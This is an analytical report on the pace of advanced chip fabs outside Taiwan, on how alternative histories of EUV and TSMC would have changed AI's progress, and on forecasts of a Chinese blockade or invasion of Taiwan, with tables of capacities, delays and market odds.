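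### Arizona, from $12 billion to $265 billion

The most direct protection against losing Taiwan's fabs is to have fabs elsewhere. In May 2020 TSMC announced a single fab in Phoenix, Arizona, which was to make 20,000 wafers a month on its 5 nm process from 2024. TSMC has repeatedly expanded the plan since then, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*.

| When | Total pledged | What TSMC planned |
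|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab and more advanced processes |
| 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab, with $6.6 billion in federal grants and up to $5 billion in loans |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Probably four or more further plants, for logic and packaging |

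Only the first fab is in production. It began making 4 nm chips in volume in late 2024, and the trade press estimates its capacity at 20,000–30,000 wafers a month. The site's customers include Nvidia, Apple and AMD, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). TSMC has finished the second building and is installing machines. It now expects to start making 3 nm chips there in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years after it began making them in Taiwan.

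udn reports that the third fab could start as early as 2028, instead of 2030 as TSMC had planned. TSMC scheduled the fifth phase's groundbreaking for December 4, 2026, with President Trump due to speak.

The $265 billion has no firm timetable. Wei said in July that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. If TSMC spent a third of its current capital budget of $60–64 billion in Arizona every year, it would take about 13 years to spend the full amount. The pledge is therefore better evidence of TSMC's intentions and of American political pressure than of how many chips Arizona will make by 2030.

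Cost is a fairly small obstacle to making advanced chips outside Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, which it can easily afford with a margin above 65%. AI companies could also afford higher chip costs, since doubling the cost of the logic dies in Nvidia's B200 would add only 2–3% to its selling price.

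In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that prevents TSMC from taking its newest process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. TSMC plans to start its A14 process in Taiwan in 2028, after which it could legally make 2 nm chips in Arizona. The restriction matters less for AI than for phones, because Nvidia's newest accelerators still use 3 nm.

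Packaging is a more serious gap. In early 2026, AI dies made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC was applying for permits for a packaging plant on the Arizona site (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Amkor plans to open its own plant nearby in 2028. Until one of these plants is running, Arizona could not readily turn its dies into finished accelerators without Taiwan.

### Japan, Germany and the other chipmakers

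TSMC has also built fabs in Japan and Germany, but so far for markets other than AI. Its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, opened in 2024 and makes image sensors and other chips on older processes. The German fab, in Dresden, will make chips for cars and industry. Neither can make AI accelerators. The second Japanese fab could, because TSMC decided in 2026 to equip it for 3 nm.

The main advanced fabs under way or recently opened outside Taiwan and South Korea are these:

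| Fab | Process | Work began | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | 2021 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | 2022 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and A16 | 2025 | Planned for 2028 at the earliest |
| TSMC Japan, second | 3 nm | 2025 | Planned for 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A | 2021 | Late 2025 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | 2022 | Planned for 2024, then 2026 |
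| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | 2023 | Planned for 2027 |

One of the two fabs that have reached volume production took about three and a half years, and the other took about four. Slow demand and shortages of skilled workers account for some of that time, so a government in a hurry might be faster, but Wei's estimate of two to three years for construction looks optimistic outside Taiwan.

Intel's 18A is the most advanced process now in production in the United States. The company uses it mainly for its own processors. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. AI companies have so far shown more interest in Intel's packaging. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that EMIB-T, a version of Intel's packaging method for large AI chips, was gaining customers. Wei replied that he welcomed the competition, because TSMC's shortage of packaging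 was limiting its customers' growth.

Samsung has gone further with AI chips. In 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's Texas fab. Samsung also makes the LPU, a chip for running trained AI models, which Nvidia acquired by buying the business behind it. One analyst called the LPU Samsung's first true inroad into AI, though Wei said TSMC was already working on the next generation of the chip. Samsung has the money to expand, but it still has to show that it can make very large dies with good yields.

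Rapidus is the most ambitious project and the least certain. The Japanese government and a group of large companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM, although no Japanese company had produced advanced logic for more than a decade. Rapidus made its first working 2 nm transistors in 2025. Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks, two designers of AI chips, have agreed to work with it, but both buy far fewer chips than Nvidia.

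Customers can't switch between these companies quickly. Wei said in July that going from the first test chips to large-scale production at a foundry takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in making switching sound slow, and his figure includes the time needed to prepare capacity. Moving a design alone takes a year or two, but five years is a fair estimate for a customer that also needs a new fab.

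Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX want to avoid that dependence by building their own fab, Terafab, which has no production capacity yet. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the project's future capacity, but it insists on running any such fab itself, according to udn. It has also sent a team to look at sites in Texas.

### How much is made outside Taiwan

TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of its advanced output. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 5 nm and finer brought in 69% of its wafer revenue. If wafers account for 85% of total revenue and cost $23,000 on average, TSMC made

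$46.7 billion × 0.85 × 0.69 / $23,000 ≈ 1.2 million wafers

in the quarter, or about 400,000 a month. The table adds guesses for the other producers. For 2030 it assumes that the fabs above open on time, that a typical new TSMC fab makes 30,000 wafers a month, and that nine of the 13 plants TSMC is building in Taiwan are for logic and the rest for packaging.

| Wafers a month, 5 nm and finer | Late 2026 | 2030 |
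|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | 375,000 | 645,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona | 25,000 | 110,000 |
| TSMC in Japan | 0 | 30,000 |
| Samsung | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Intel | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 15,000 |
| Share outside Taiwan | 20% | 33% |

The present share could be from 15% to 25%, because Samsung and Intel don't publish their output. It is lower than the 31% that the American chip industry's 2024 report gave for 2022, a figure that measured capacity rather than output and included 7 nm. The 2030 figure is more uncertain. If the overseas projects slip by two years, as several already have, it would be nearer 22%. If TSMC speeds up in Arizona and Samsung wins more customers, it could reach 40%.

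Even in the favorable case, Taiwan's output keeps growing. On these figures, the rest of the world would make about 315,000 advanced wafers a month in 2030, more than three times as many as now but only half as many as Taiwan. TSMC said in 2025 that around 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and finer would be in Arizona once the $165 billion plan was complete.

The share of AI accelerators made without Taiwan is much smaller, because the dies also need packaging. That share is close to zero today, excluding Huawei's chips and a few designs such as the LPU. It might be 15–25% in 2030 if the packaging plants in Arizona open as planned and there is enough memory.

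In 2025 AI used only about a tenth of the world's advanced wafers. In an emergency, the advanced wafers made outside Taiwan could have met that demand if AI chip designs had suited the fabs that made them. By 2027 AI's demand may have grown so much that even a third of the world's advanced wafers would fall well short of it.

### Whether new fabs will come too late

Some people argue that none of this building will matter much for AI. On Wei's figures, a fab begun in December 2026 would open around 2029 and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. If AI becomes transformative in 2028, developers will have built it with chips from Taiwan, and today's pledges will have made no difference.

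By the same argument, location also doesn't matter much if AI advances slowly. Companies can buy chips from abroad, put data centers wherever power is cheap and rent models over the internet. The countries that put AI to the best use would then gain most, much as countries grew rich by using oil rather than by refining it.

One reply is that the choice between fast and slow leaves out the years in between. TSMC started its second and third Arizona fabs years ago, and they should open in 2027 and 2028. The fabs it starts now would matter for anything that happens after about 2030. As long as the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, a fab that reaches full output only a year before the decisive moment contributes almost as much as one that opened much earlier.

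The claim about slow progress is weak for a different reason, because it assumes that trade continues. The export controls on China show that governments can restrict trade, and a war could stop it altogether. Chips are also harder to replace than oil, because so few companies can make them and a buyer can't easily check a finished chip for hidden backdoors. A country with ten times as much compute as its rival could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, whoever had invented it. Still, in peacetime these points are mostly about who owns the chips, and the owner need not be in the country that made them.

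The objection holds for the next two or three years. No fab started now can reduce the dependence on Taiwan before 2029, so anyone who expects transformative AI by then should put other measures first. Packaging plants outside Taiwan take only one or two years to build. Chip designers could adapt a design to Samsung's or Intel's process in advance. They could also store finished logic dies abroad. At $900 per GPU, the dies for a million B200s would cost $900 million, which is little for Nvidia. But while wafers are scarce, Nvidia would have to give up sales to store dies.

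## Whether AI would have come later had this history gone otherwise

This history could have gone differently in three main ways. EUV could have failed or arrived much later, TSMC could have lost its lead or never existed, or the same industry could have grown up in another country. In each case, the effect on AI would have depended on which chips developers had and how long worse chips would have delayed them.

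### The models that didn't need EUV

TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, used immersion machines for all its finest layers. N7 had been in volume production for more than a year when TSMC (2019) announced that customers were shipping products made on N7+, the company's first process to use EUV. N7+ used EUV for at most four layers, according to Shilov (2019), and fitted only 15–20% more transistors than N7 into the same area. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* calls N7+ "an orphan," because N7 designs could not simply be moved to it.

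Nvidia's A100 uses the N7 process. Epoch AI counts 85 notable models trained on the A100, more than on any other chip. The V100 is second with 68 and Google's TPU v3 is third with 44, and both use even older processes. The pattern is the same for the leading models of the period.

| Model | Announced | Training chip | Process | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 12 nm | No |
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU v4 | 7 nm | Probably not |
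| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 (reported) | 7 nm | No |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | TPU v4 | 7 nm | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 5 nm family | Yes |

AI developers could probably have reached GPT-4's level on schedule without EUV, though some of the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI has never confirmed the widely repeated report that it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which were made without EUV. Google describes the TPU v4's process only as 7 nm, which could mean N7+, TSMC's 7 nm process with EUV, but N7+ had few customers.

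EUV might still have helped AI indirectly, by moving phone makers to 5 nm in 2020 and freeing 7 nm capacity for others, but AI needed very little of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022. At perhaps 35 usable chips per wafer, that took about 4,200 wafers, or 1,400 a month. TSMC was then making well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) did not depend on EUV either, since Micron was still making its HBM without it in 2025.

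### Where the gain in each chip came from

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, compares the company's data-center chips of 2012 and 2024. The number of operations per second they perform when running a trained model rose about 5,000-fold. The factors Dally gives for this increase have a product of 4,800. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

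| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies in one package | 2 | 8% |

Dally explained these factors in a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). A circuit that multiplies two numbers has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each cuts the energy to about a quarter. Instructions matter because fetching and decoding one takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A newer instruction multiplies two small matrices, which takes 128 operations, and uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for fetching and decoding.

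His figure for the manufacturing process is probably too low. He derived it from performance per watt, and Nvidia has an interest in crediting its own designers. TSMC, which has the opposite interest, advertises a power saving of up to 55% from 16 nm to 7 nm, and WikiChip Fuse gives TSMC's figure for the step from 7 nm to 5 nm as 30%. Together these come to

1 / (0.45 × 0.70) ≈ 3.2

or slightly more than Dally allows for the longer stretch from 28 nm to 4 nm. The number of transistors per square millimeter also rose about tenfold between his two chips. The circuits behind the complex instructions need many transistors, so part of the gain that he credits to instructions would not have fitted on a 28 nm die.

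The 5,000-fold figure is also for running models with 4-bit numbers, whereas developers have mostly trained them with 16-bit and, more recently, 8-bit numbers. If we compare the chips at 16 bits, the manufacturing process accounts for a larger share of the improvement.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
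| Power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Operations per second per watt | 0.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 trillion |

Performance per watt rose 1.8-fold from the A100 to the H100, and the 30% power saving from the new manufacturing process accounts for a factor of 1.4. It rose another 1.6-fold from the H100 to the B200 with almost no change of process, so better design and packaging must have supplied nearly all of that gain. Over the four years, the process accounts for about a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

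That share may rise. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from shorter numbers were gone by 2025, because formats had already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

### Turning worse chips into lost time

If every chip had been L times worse and developers had bought just as many, they would have reached any given amount of compute later, by

delay = ln L / ln g

years, where g is the factor by which compute grows each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, chips four times worse would have cost ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.9 years.

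Assuming fivefold growth may understate the delay. The largest training runs have grown partly by lasting longer and by taking a bigger share of the available chips, and neither can continue forever. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of new AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate developers would need 1.5 years to make up the same fourfold loss from worse chips.

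TSMC advertises power savings of 30–36% for a full process node, which means about 1.5 times as much computation from the same electricity. By the same formula, each lost node causes a delay of about three months if compute grows fivefold a year, and about five months if it grows 2.5-fold.

A different calculation is needed if chips stop improving for a whole period, because the loss then keeps growing. If hardware normally contributes a factor h each year, a climb that would have taken T years takes

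T × ln g / (ln g − ln h)

Epoch AI estimated in an earlier breakdown that the speed of training chips had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2018. If g is 5 and T is six years, losing that gain makes the climb 1.6 years longer. The table repeats the calculation with other rates. Dally's threefold gain over 12 years equals about 1.10-fold a year, and one full node every two and a half years equals about 1.18-fold a year. The last row uses Epoch AI's current figure for the growth in performance per dollar since 2023.

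| What is missing for six years | Yearly factor (h) | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process gains, by Dally's estimate | 1.10 | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
| Process gains, by TSMC's figures | 1.18 | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| All gains in performance per dollar | 1.49 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |

The case in the last row is far worse than anything a manufacturing failure would have caused, because Nvidia and Google would still have improved their chip designs.

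### If EUV had failed or come ten years later

EUV arrived a decade or more late. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* reports that chipmakers developed new materials, chip architectures and packaging while they waited for it. If EUV had been delayed another decade, to 2029, or had never worked, the A100 would still have come out in 2020.

A 5 nm process would probably still have arrived without EUV, but at a higher cost. TSMC compared its real 5 nm process with a hypothetical one using only multiple patterning. WikiChip Fuse measured the bars in TSMC's graph and estimated that the real process needs about 81 masks and the hypothetical one about 115, compared with 87 at 7 nm. SemiWiki gives lower counts for the real processes, 70 at 5 nm and 78 at 7 nm, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

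Burn Lin, who had persuaded the industry to adopt immersion lithography, told an interviewer that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the immersion machines it already had (Taipei Times (2023)). Immersion machines can print finer lines than a 5 nm process needs. Two rounds of doubling can bring lines to within 19 nm of one another, according to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, a blog post by the specialist chentfred, while WikiChip Fuse estimates 30 nm for TSMC's 5 nm process. Cutting the lines to shape and connecting them to other layers is harder and takes many more exposures. According to another article on SemiWiki, 5 nm is about as far as Chinese chipmakers could go this way. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's first 3 nm process used about 25 EUV layers. Replacing each one would have taken several immersion layers.

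The extra masks would also have lowered yields. According to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, TSMC's 5 nm process had about 0.10 defects per square centimeter in 2020, partly because EUV had removed so many steps. If defects rise in proportion to the number of masks, using 115 masks instead of 81 would raise that to 0.14 and cut the yield of an 8 cm² die from 45% to 32%. Making the same number of working dies would then take 1.4 times as many wafers. If each wafer also cost 1.4 times as much, the dies would cost about twice as much, which would add only 2–3% to the price of a B200.

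AI companies could easily have paid that, and until 2025 they could also have found the wafers, because they used only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic. But in 2026 wafers became scarce. If AI companies had been unable to get more, the lower yield would have left them with about 70% as many chips, a delay of about four months at 2.5-fold annual growth.

In this history, an equivalent of the H100 might have appeared around 2023 or 2024 instead of 2022, and the accelerators of 2026 would still be on 5 nm instead of 3 nm. Losing one node means a delay of three to five months, and the wafer shortage brings the total to as much as nine. If 5 nm had proved impractical for large dies, the industry would have lost two nodes, a delay of six to 11 months before counting any shortage. By 2029, an industry still at 5 nm would be three nodes behind, a delay of nine to 16 months.

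These figures are more likely too high than too low, because they assume that an industry without EUV would lose the whole benefit of each node. Some of that benefit does not come from finer printing. TSMC credits a new transistor material in its 5 nm process with an 18% gain in performance. Its A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which should cut power use by 15–20% with hardly any increase in density.

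### If TSMC had fallen behind or never existed

TSMC could have lost its lead in the 2010s, for example by choosing the wrong method for its transistor gates at 28 nm. Samsung would then have been the main alternative. It launched a 7 nm process with EUV in October 2018, according to bit-tech. In 2021 IBM began selling servers with a 602 mm² processor that Samsung made on that process, so Samsung could make large dies too.

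Samsung's chips would have been somewhat worse. The gaming die it made for Nvidia in 2020 had about two thirds as many transistors per square millimeter as the A100, which TSMC made. SemiWiki puts Samsung's 5 nm process at about 125 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly halfway between TSMC's 7 nm process (90 million) and its 5 nm process (171 million). TSMC took two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm, so Samsung was about a year, or half a node, behind, which would have delayed AI by two or three months.

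Poor yields could have made the gap larger. If Samsung's 4 nm yields were as low as Korean newspapers reported, a die as large as the H100's would have been very hard for it to make. Designers could have used several smaller dies instead, as Xilinx did in 2011. But by the time of those reports, Samsung had already lost Apple's orders and many of Nvidia's. Without a strong TSMC, Samsung would have had that business and the experience that comes from filling a fab with large orders. Intel might have tried harder to serve outside customers, and GlobalFoundries might not have abandoned 7 nm. The three rivals could then have come close to where TSMC was, though sharing the market would have left each with less money to develop the next node. A loss of up to one node, or three to five months, seems a reasonable estimate.

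Packaging would probably not have held AI back much longer, since UMC, ASE and Intel could all do similar work.

The effect of TSMC never existing is much harder to estimate. Small design companies might have depended on spare capacity in rivals' factories for several more years. Nvidia could have survived that, because the European chipmaker SGS-Thomson made its first products. But with fewer and smaller design companies, graphics chips might have improved more slowly in the 1990s and 2000s.

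Dally argues that this would have delayed the start of modern AI. The algorithms behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s and large collections of images existed by about 2009, so in his view only computing power was missing. He works for the company that supplied it, but the dates support his view. But training AlexNet took only two gaming cards and a week or two. If the cards had been half as fast, the researchers could have bought four or waited twice as long. A delay of a few years in graphics chips would therefore have delayed AlexNet by less than that, and perhaps hardly at all.

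### If the industry had grown up elsewhere

Suppose the leading foundry had been in South Korea, Japan or the United States, and Nikon had built the EUV machines. If that foundry and Nikon had been as capable as TSMC and ASML, AI developers would have had the same chips at the same time. Higher manufacturing costs would have made little difference.

The place of manufacture would not have decided who used the chips, either. Taiwan makes nearly all of them, but Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American companies had the money, the data centers and the researchers, and would have bought the chips from South Korea or Japan just as readily.

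The exception is mainland China. If the leading foundry had been in Shanghai, Beijing could have withheld chips from American developers, as Washington now withholds them from Chinese ones. American and allied governments would presumably have paid for an alternative, and until it was ready China would have had a large advantage. But this history would have required much more than a few different decisions, because in 2010 Chinese chipmakers were several years behind and relied on foreign tools.

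For the other countries, the main difference is the risk of losing supply in the future. South Korea has a hostile neighbor, and Japan has even more earthquakes than Taiwan, but no larger power claims either as its territory.

### Whether spending would have stayed the same

All these estimates assume that companies would have bought the same number of chips even if the chips had been worse. That is a large assumption, because most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, this roughly accounts for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Spending makes up more than three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

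The events of 2023 suggest that spending on AI chips did not depend much on the chips getting better. The total computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

Buyers might still have reacted to worse chips later on. If compute costs L times as much, they may buy less of it by a factor of L^e, and the delay becomes

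delay = e × ln L / ln g

The earlier estimates assume that e is 1, which means total spending stays the same. If companies had been determined to reach a certain level of compute and willing to pay more for it, e might have been 0.5. If the higher cost had put investors off, it might have been 1.5. For two lost nodes and 2.5-fold growth, the delay is about five months when e is 0.5, 11 months when it is 1 and about 16 months when it is 1.5.

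Companies had plenty of room to spend more in 2023, but they have less now. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They could still borrow, but if chips had been much worse, they could no longer have covered the extra spending from their own earnings.

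Electricity is the other limit. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it used only B200s, the chips alone would draw about 0.66 gigawatts. Chips one node behind would draw about 1 gigawatt for the same computing power. At the same ratio, being one node behind would raise the power needed for all the AI capacity that American data centers are adding in 2026 from about 20 gigawatts to 30. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a power shortage could have made the delay longer than the formula's estimate.

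Competition between several foundries would have brought AI sooner, probably through higher output rather than lower prices. If rivals had forced TSMC to halve its price for the B200's logic dies, the saving would have been only 1–2% of the chip's selling price. Memory makes up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If competing foundries had provided 20% more packaging in 2024 or 20% more wafers in 2026, AI companies could have been about two months ahead (ln 1.2 / ln 2.5), as long as they also had enough memory.

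The first two of these estimates for the end of 2026 come mainly from the calculations above, and the third is largely a guess.

| Different history | Accelerators in 2026 | Likely delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV fails or comes ten years later | Still at 5 nm, or at 7 nm in the worst case | 3–12 months |
| TSMC falls behind in the 2010s | Up to one node behind | 0–6 months |
| TSMC never exists | Unclear | 0–3 years |
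| Same technology, centered in South Korea, Japan or the US | The same | About zero |

### Whether the boom would have begun at all

The formulas are based on compute continuing to grow fivefold or 2.5-fold a year. But those rates resulted from this history, above all from the investment boom that began after ChatGPT. If the boom had started two years later, the delay would have been about two years, however good the chips were.

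If EUV alone had failed, the AI boom would very probably still have begun on time, because the models that set it off ran on chips made without EUV. A weaker foundry industry might not have stopped it either. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. With chips that did half as much computing per dollar, it would have cost perhaps $200 million, still a small fraction of the $10 billion that Microsoft was reportedly investing in OpenAI at the time. Running ChatGPT for millions of users would also have cost twice as much, which might have led OpenAI to release it more cautiously.

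The 2010s are a greater source of doubt. Most AI research then relied on small budgets and chips designed for games. Slower chips would have meant fewer experiments, and researchers might have taken longer to discover that larger models kept getting better. But a shortage of compute can also push researchers toward more efficient methods. If each year compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves, a fourfold loss in hardware causes a delay of only about half a year (ln 4 / ln 15). Nobody knows how much of that progress in methods researchers would have made with fewer chips for testing.

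## How likely a conflict over Taiwan is, and whether AI changes the odds

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The effect of a conflict on the chip supply depends on how far China goes.

### From inspections to invasion

China could begin with a quarantine, in which its coast guard would inspect or turn back some ships bound for Taiwan and call this law enforcement. In a blockade, which is an act of war, its navy and air force would stop most traffic to the island. In an invasion, its troops would land on the main island.

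Any of these could halt production at Taiwan's fabs. A fab that runs out of power or chemicals can restart after the crisis, though it may need months to return to full output. Replacing a fab destroyed in the fighting would take years.

Taiwan could get its chips out more easily than it could get supplies in. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the roughly 375,000 advanced wafers that TSMC makes in Taiwan each month weigh

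375,000 × 0.13 kg ≈ 49 tonnes

before packing, and one large cargo plane could carry them. A quarantine that left the airports open would hardly affect exports. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and most of it has to come by ship.

In the 26 blockade war games reported in *Lights Out?* (CSIS, 2025), energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Without new deliveries, natural gas lasted about ten days, coal seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. Gas supplies more than 40% of Taiwan's electricity, but TSMC uses only about 8% of the total, so the government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off other users. Once the coal ran out too, it would have little power left to ration. The fabs would also be using up their photoresists, which they can't store for long. A complete blockade would therefore probably stop production within about two months, even if the fabs were undamaged. American-led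 convoys could bring in supplies, but with heavy losses of ships and lives.

An invasion would be much harder for China. CSIS researchers simulated one 24 times for a 2023 report, and in most runs China failed to take the island, though the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Isegoria's *Why start a war with America when you might avoid one?* (2025) describes a two-day exercise at Syracuse University in which American experts planned China's campaign. The exercise suggested that US military planners, who concentrate on huge landings and opening strikes against American bases, may misread what Beijing would want to do.

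China's recent exercises also look more like preparation for isolating Taiwan. In early November 2026, more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard vessels were operating in the western Pacific. Four of the naval groups were between Taiwan and Guam, where the United States has major bases. Analysts at two Washington think tanks thought China might be rehearsing cutting Taiwan off from its partners, according to UA.News' *Analysts suggest China may be practicing Taiwan isolation*. Taiwanese economists are looking for ways to keep the island supplied during an unannounced Chinese blockade, according to StrategyPage's *China* (2026).

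### Why China couldn't just take over the fabs

Invading Taiwan would be a poor way for China to acquire a chip industry. TSMC's machines need parts and service from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and its fabs need Japanese photoresists and American software. Those countries' governments already restrict sales to Chinese fabs, and they would almost certainly cut off fabs under Chinese occupation.

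The skills would be just as hard to replace. Ben Thompson's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025) concludes that a proposal for TSMC to take over Intel's fabs wouldn't work. Nearly every step differs between two foundries, and each tunes its chemicals and equipment to its own process, so TSMC could at best rebuild Intel's fabs with the existing machines. Engineers from SMIC would have a similar problem in a TSMC fab unless TSMC's staff helped them. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a small number of people hold much of the crucial knowledge, and that China would struggle to win their cooperation after a war. China might learn something useful, but the main effect would be that everyone lost Taiwan's production.

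China's best chance of getting working fabs is a political settlement. The same post suggests that China could use a blockade, or the seizure of outlying islands, to bargain for looser export controls or access to TSMC. A quarantine that ended in such a deal might bring China more chips than a successful invasion would.

### What forecasters and governments expect

Most of the explicit probabilities come from forecasting platforms. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) gave a 20% chance of an invasion by "2028", and by October they had lowered it to 15%. "By 2028" here means before the start of 2028, because Metaculus settled the "2025" entry on January 1 of that year.

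Manifold, where people bet play money, had a similar question, *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* The forum post cites slightly higher Manifold figures. The post gives Xi Jinping's age as 72 and refers to his September 2025 remarks about living to 150, so it was written between then and June 2026. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* reports the most recent number, a price from Polymarket, where people bet real money.

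| Platform | Date | Event, as worded | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | "Full-scale invasion" | 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030, 41% before 2035 |
| Manifold | July 2025 | "Military attack with the intention to invade" | 20% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | "Full-scale invasion" | 15% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | "Full-scale blockade" | 40% before 2030, 70% before 2035 |
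| Manifold | Between September 2025 and June 2026 | "Invasion," in the post's summary | About 22% by the end of 2027, 37% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | July 29, 2026 | "Invade Taiwan" | 13% by the end of 2027 |

The fall from 20% to 13% doesn't show that forecasters have become calmer, because there was less time left. If a 20% risk is spread evenly over the 30 months from July 2025 to the end of 2027, the risk for the last 17 months alone is

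1 − 0.8^(17/30) ≈ 12%

or almost exactly the Polymarket price.

That price probably overstates how likely traders think an invasion is. Someone who puts the chance at 7% can pay 87 cents to bet against an invasion and get back 93 cents on average. That is a gain of 7% over 17 months, only a little more than safe bonds pay, so few people would bother to push the price down. The market is also thin, with only about $16,400 traded that day.

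American officials are more skeptical that China will invade in 2027. In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027," have no fixed timeline for unification, and recognize the high risk of failure. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two statements are compatible because China can prepare to be able to win by 2027 without planning to invade that year.

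The Washington Times (2026) said the assessment played down China's large and continuing military exercises, and The National Interest (2026) complained that it hedged on which kind of Taiwan crisis was most likely.

By October, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign has slowed the military's preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a command body that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials worry more about another win for the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, and one of them said this would make 2028 tense.

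Taiwan's government has moved its date too. In late November its deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said people were now talking about 2028, as il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione* reports. By a week later the DPP had won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes a national victory more likely. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that the 2027 countdown exaggerated the danger of war. His argument has some force, because the feared date moves back a year each time it approaches.

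Experts also agree more about blockades than about invasions. In a CSIS survey from around the end of 2023, only 27% of American experts thought China could carry out an amphibious invasion with its existing forces, while large majorities thought it could impose a quarantine or a blockade.

A reasonable estimate for the chance of an invasion, or of a blockade long enough to stop the fabs, is 4% a year, with a range of 2–7%. The October 2025 Metaculus forecast for an invasion implies roughly the upper end. The lower end fits the officials' doubts about the Chinese military, and the risk in 2027 is probably closer to that end. Metaculus' 40% forecast for a blockade before 2030 would imply about 11% a year, but it came from only 86 people, and many blockades would end in a deal or a retreat before Taiwan's coal ran out.

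### The silicon shield

For years, people on the island and abroad have argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. China needs the chips and a war would probably destroy the fabs, so China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone. The United States needs the chips too, which gives it a reason to defend Taiwan.

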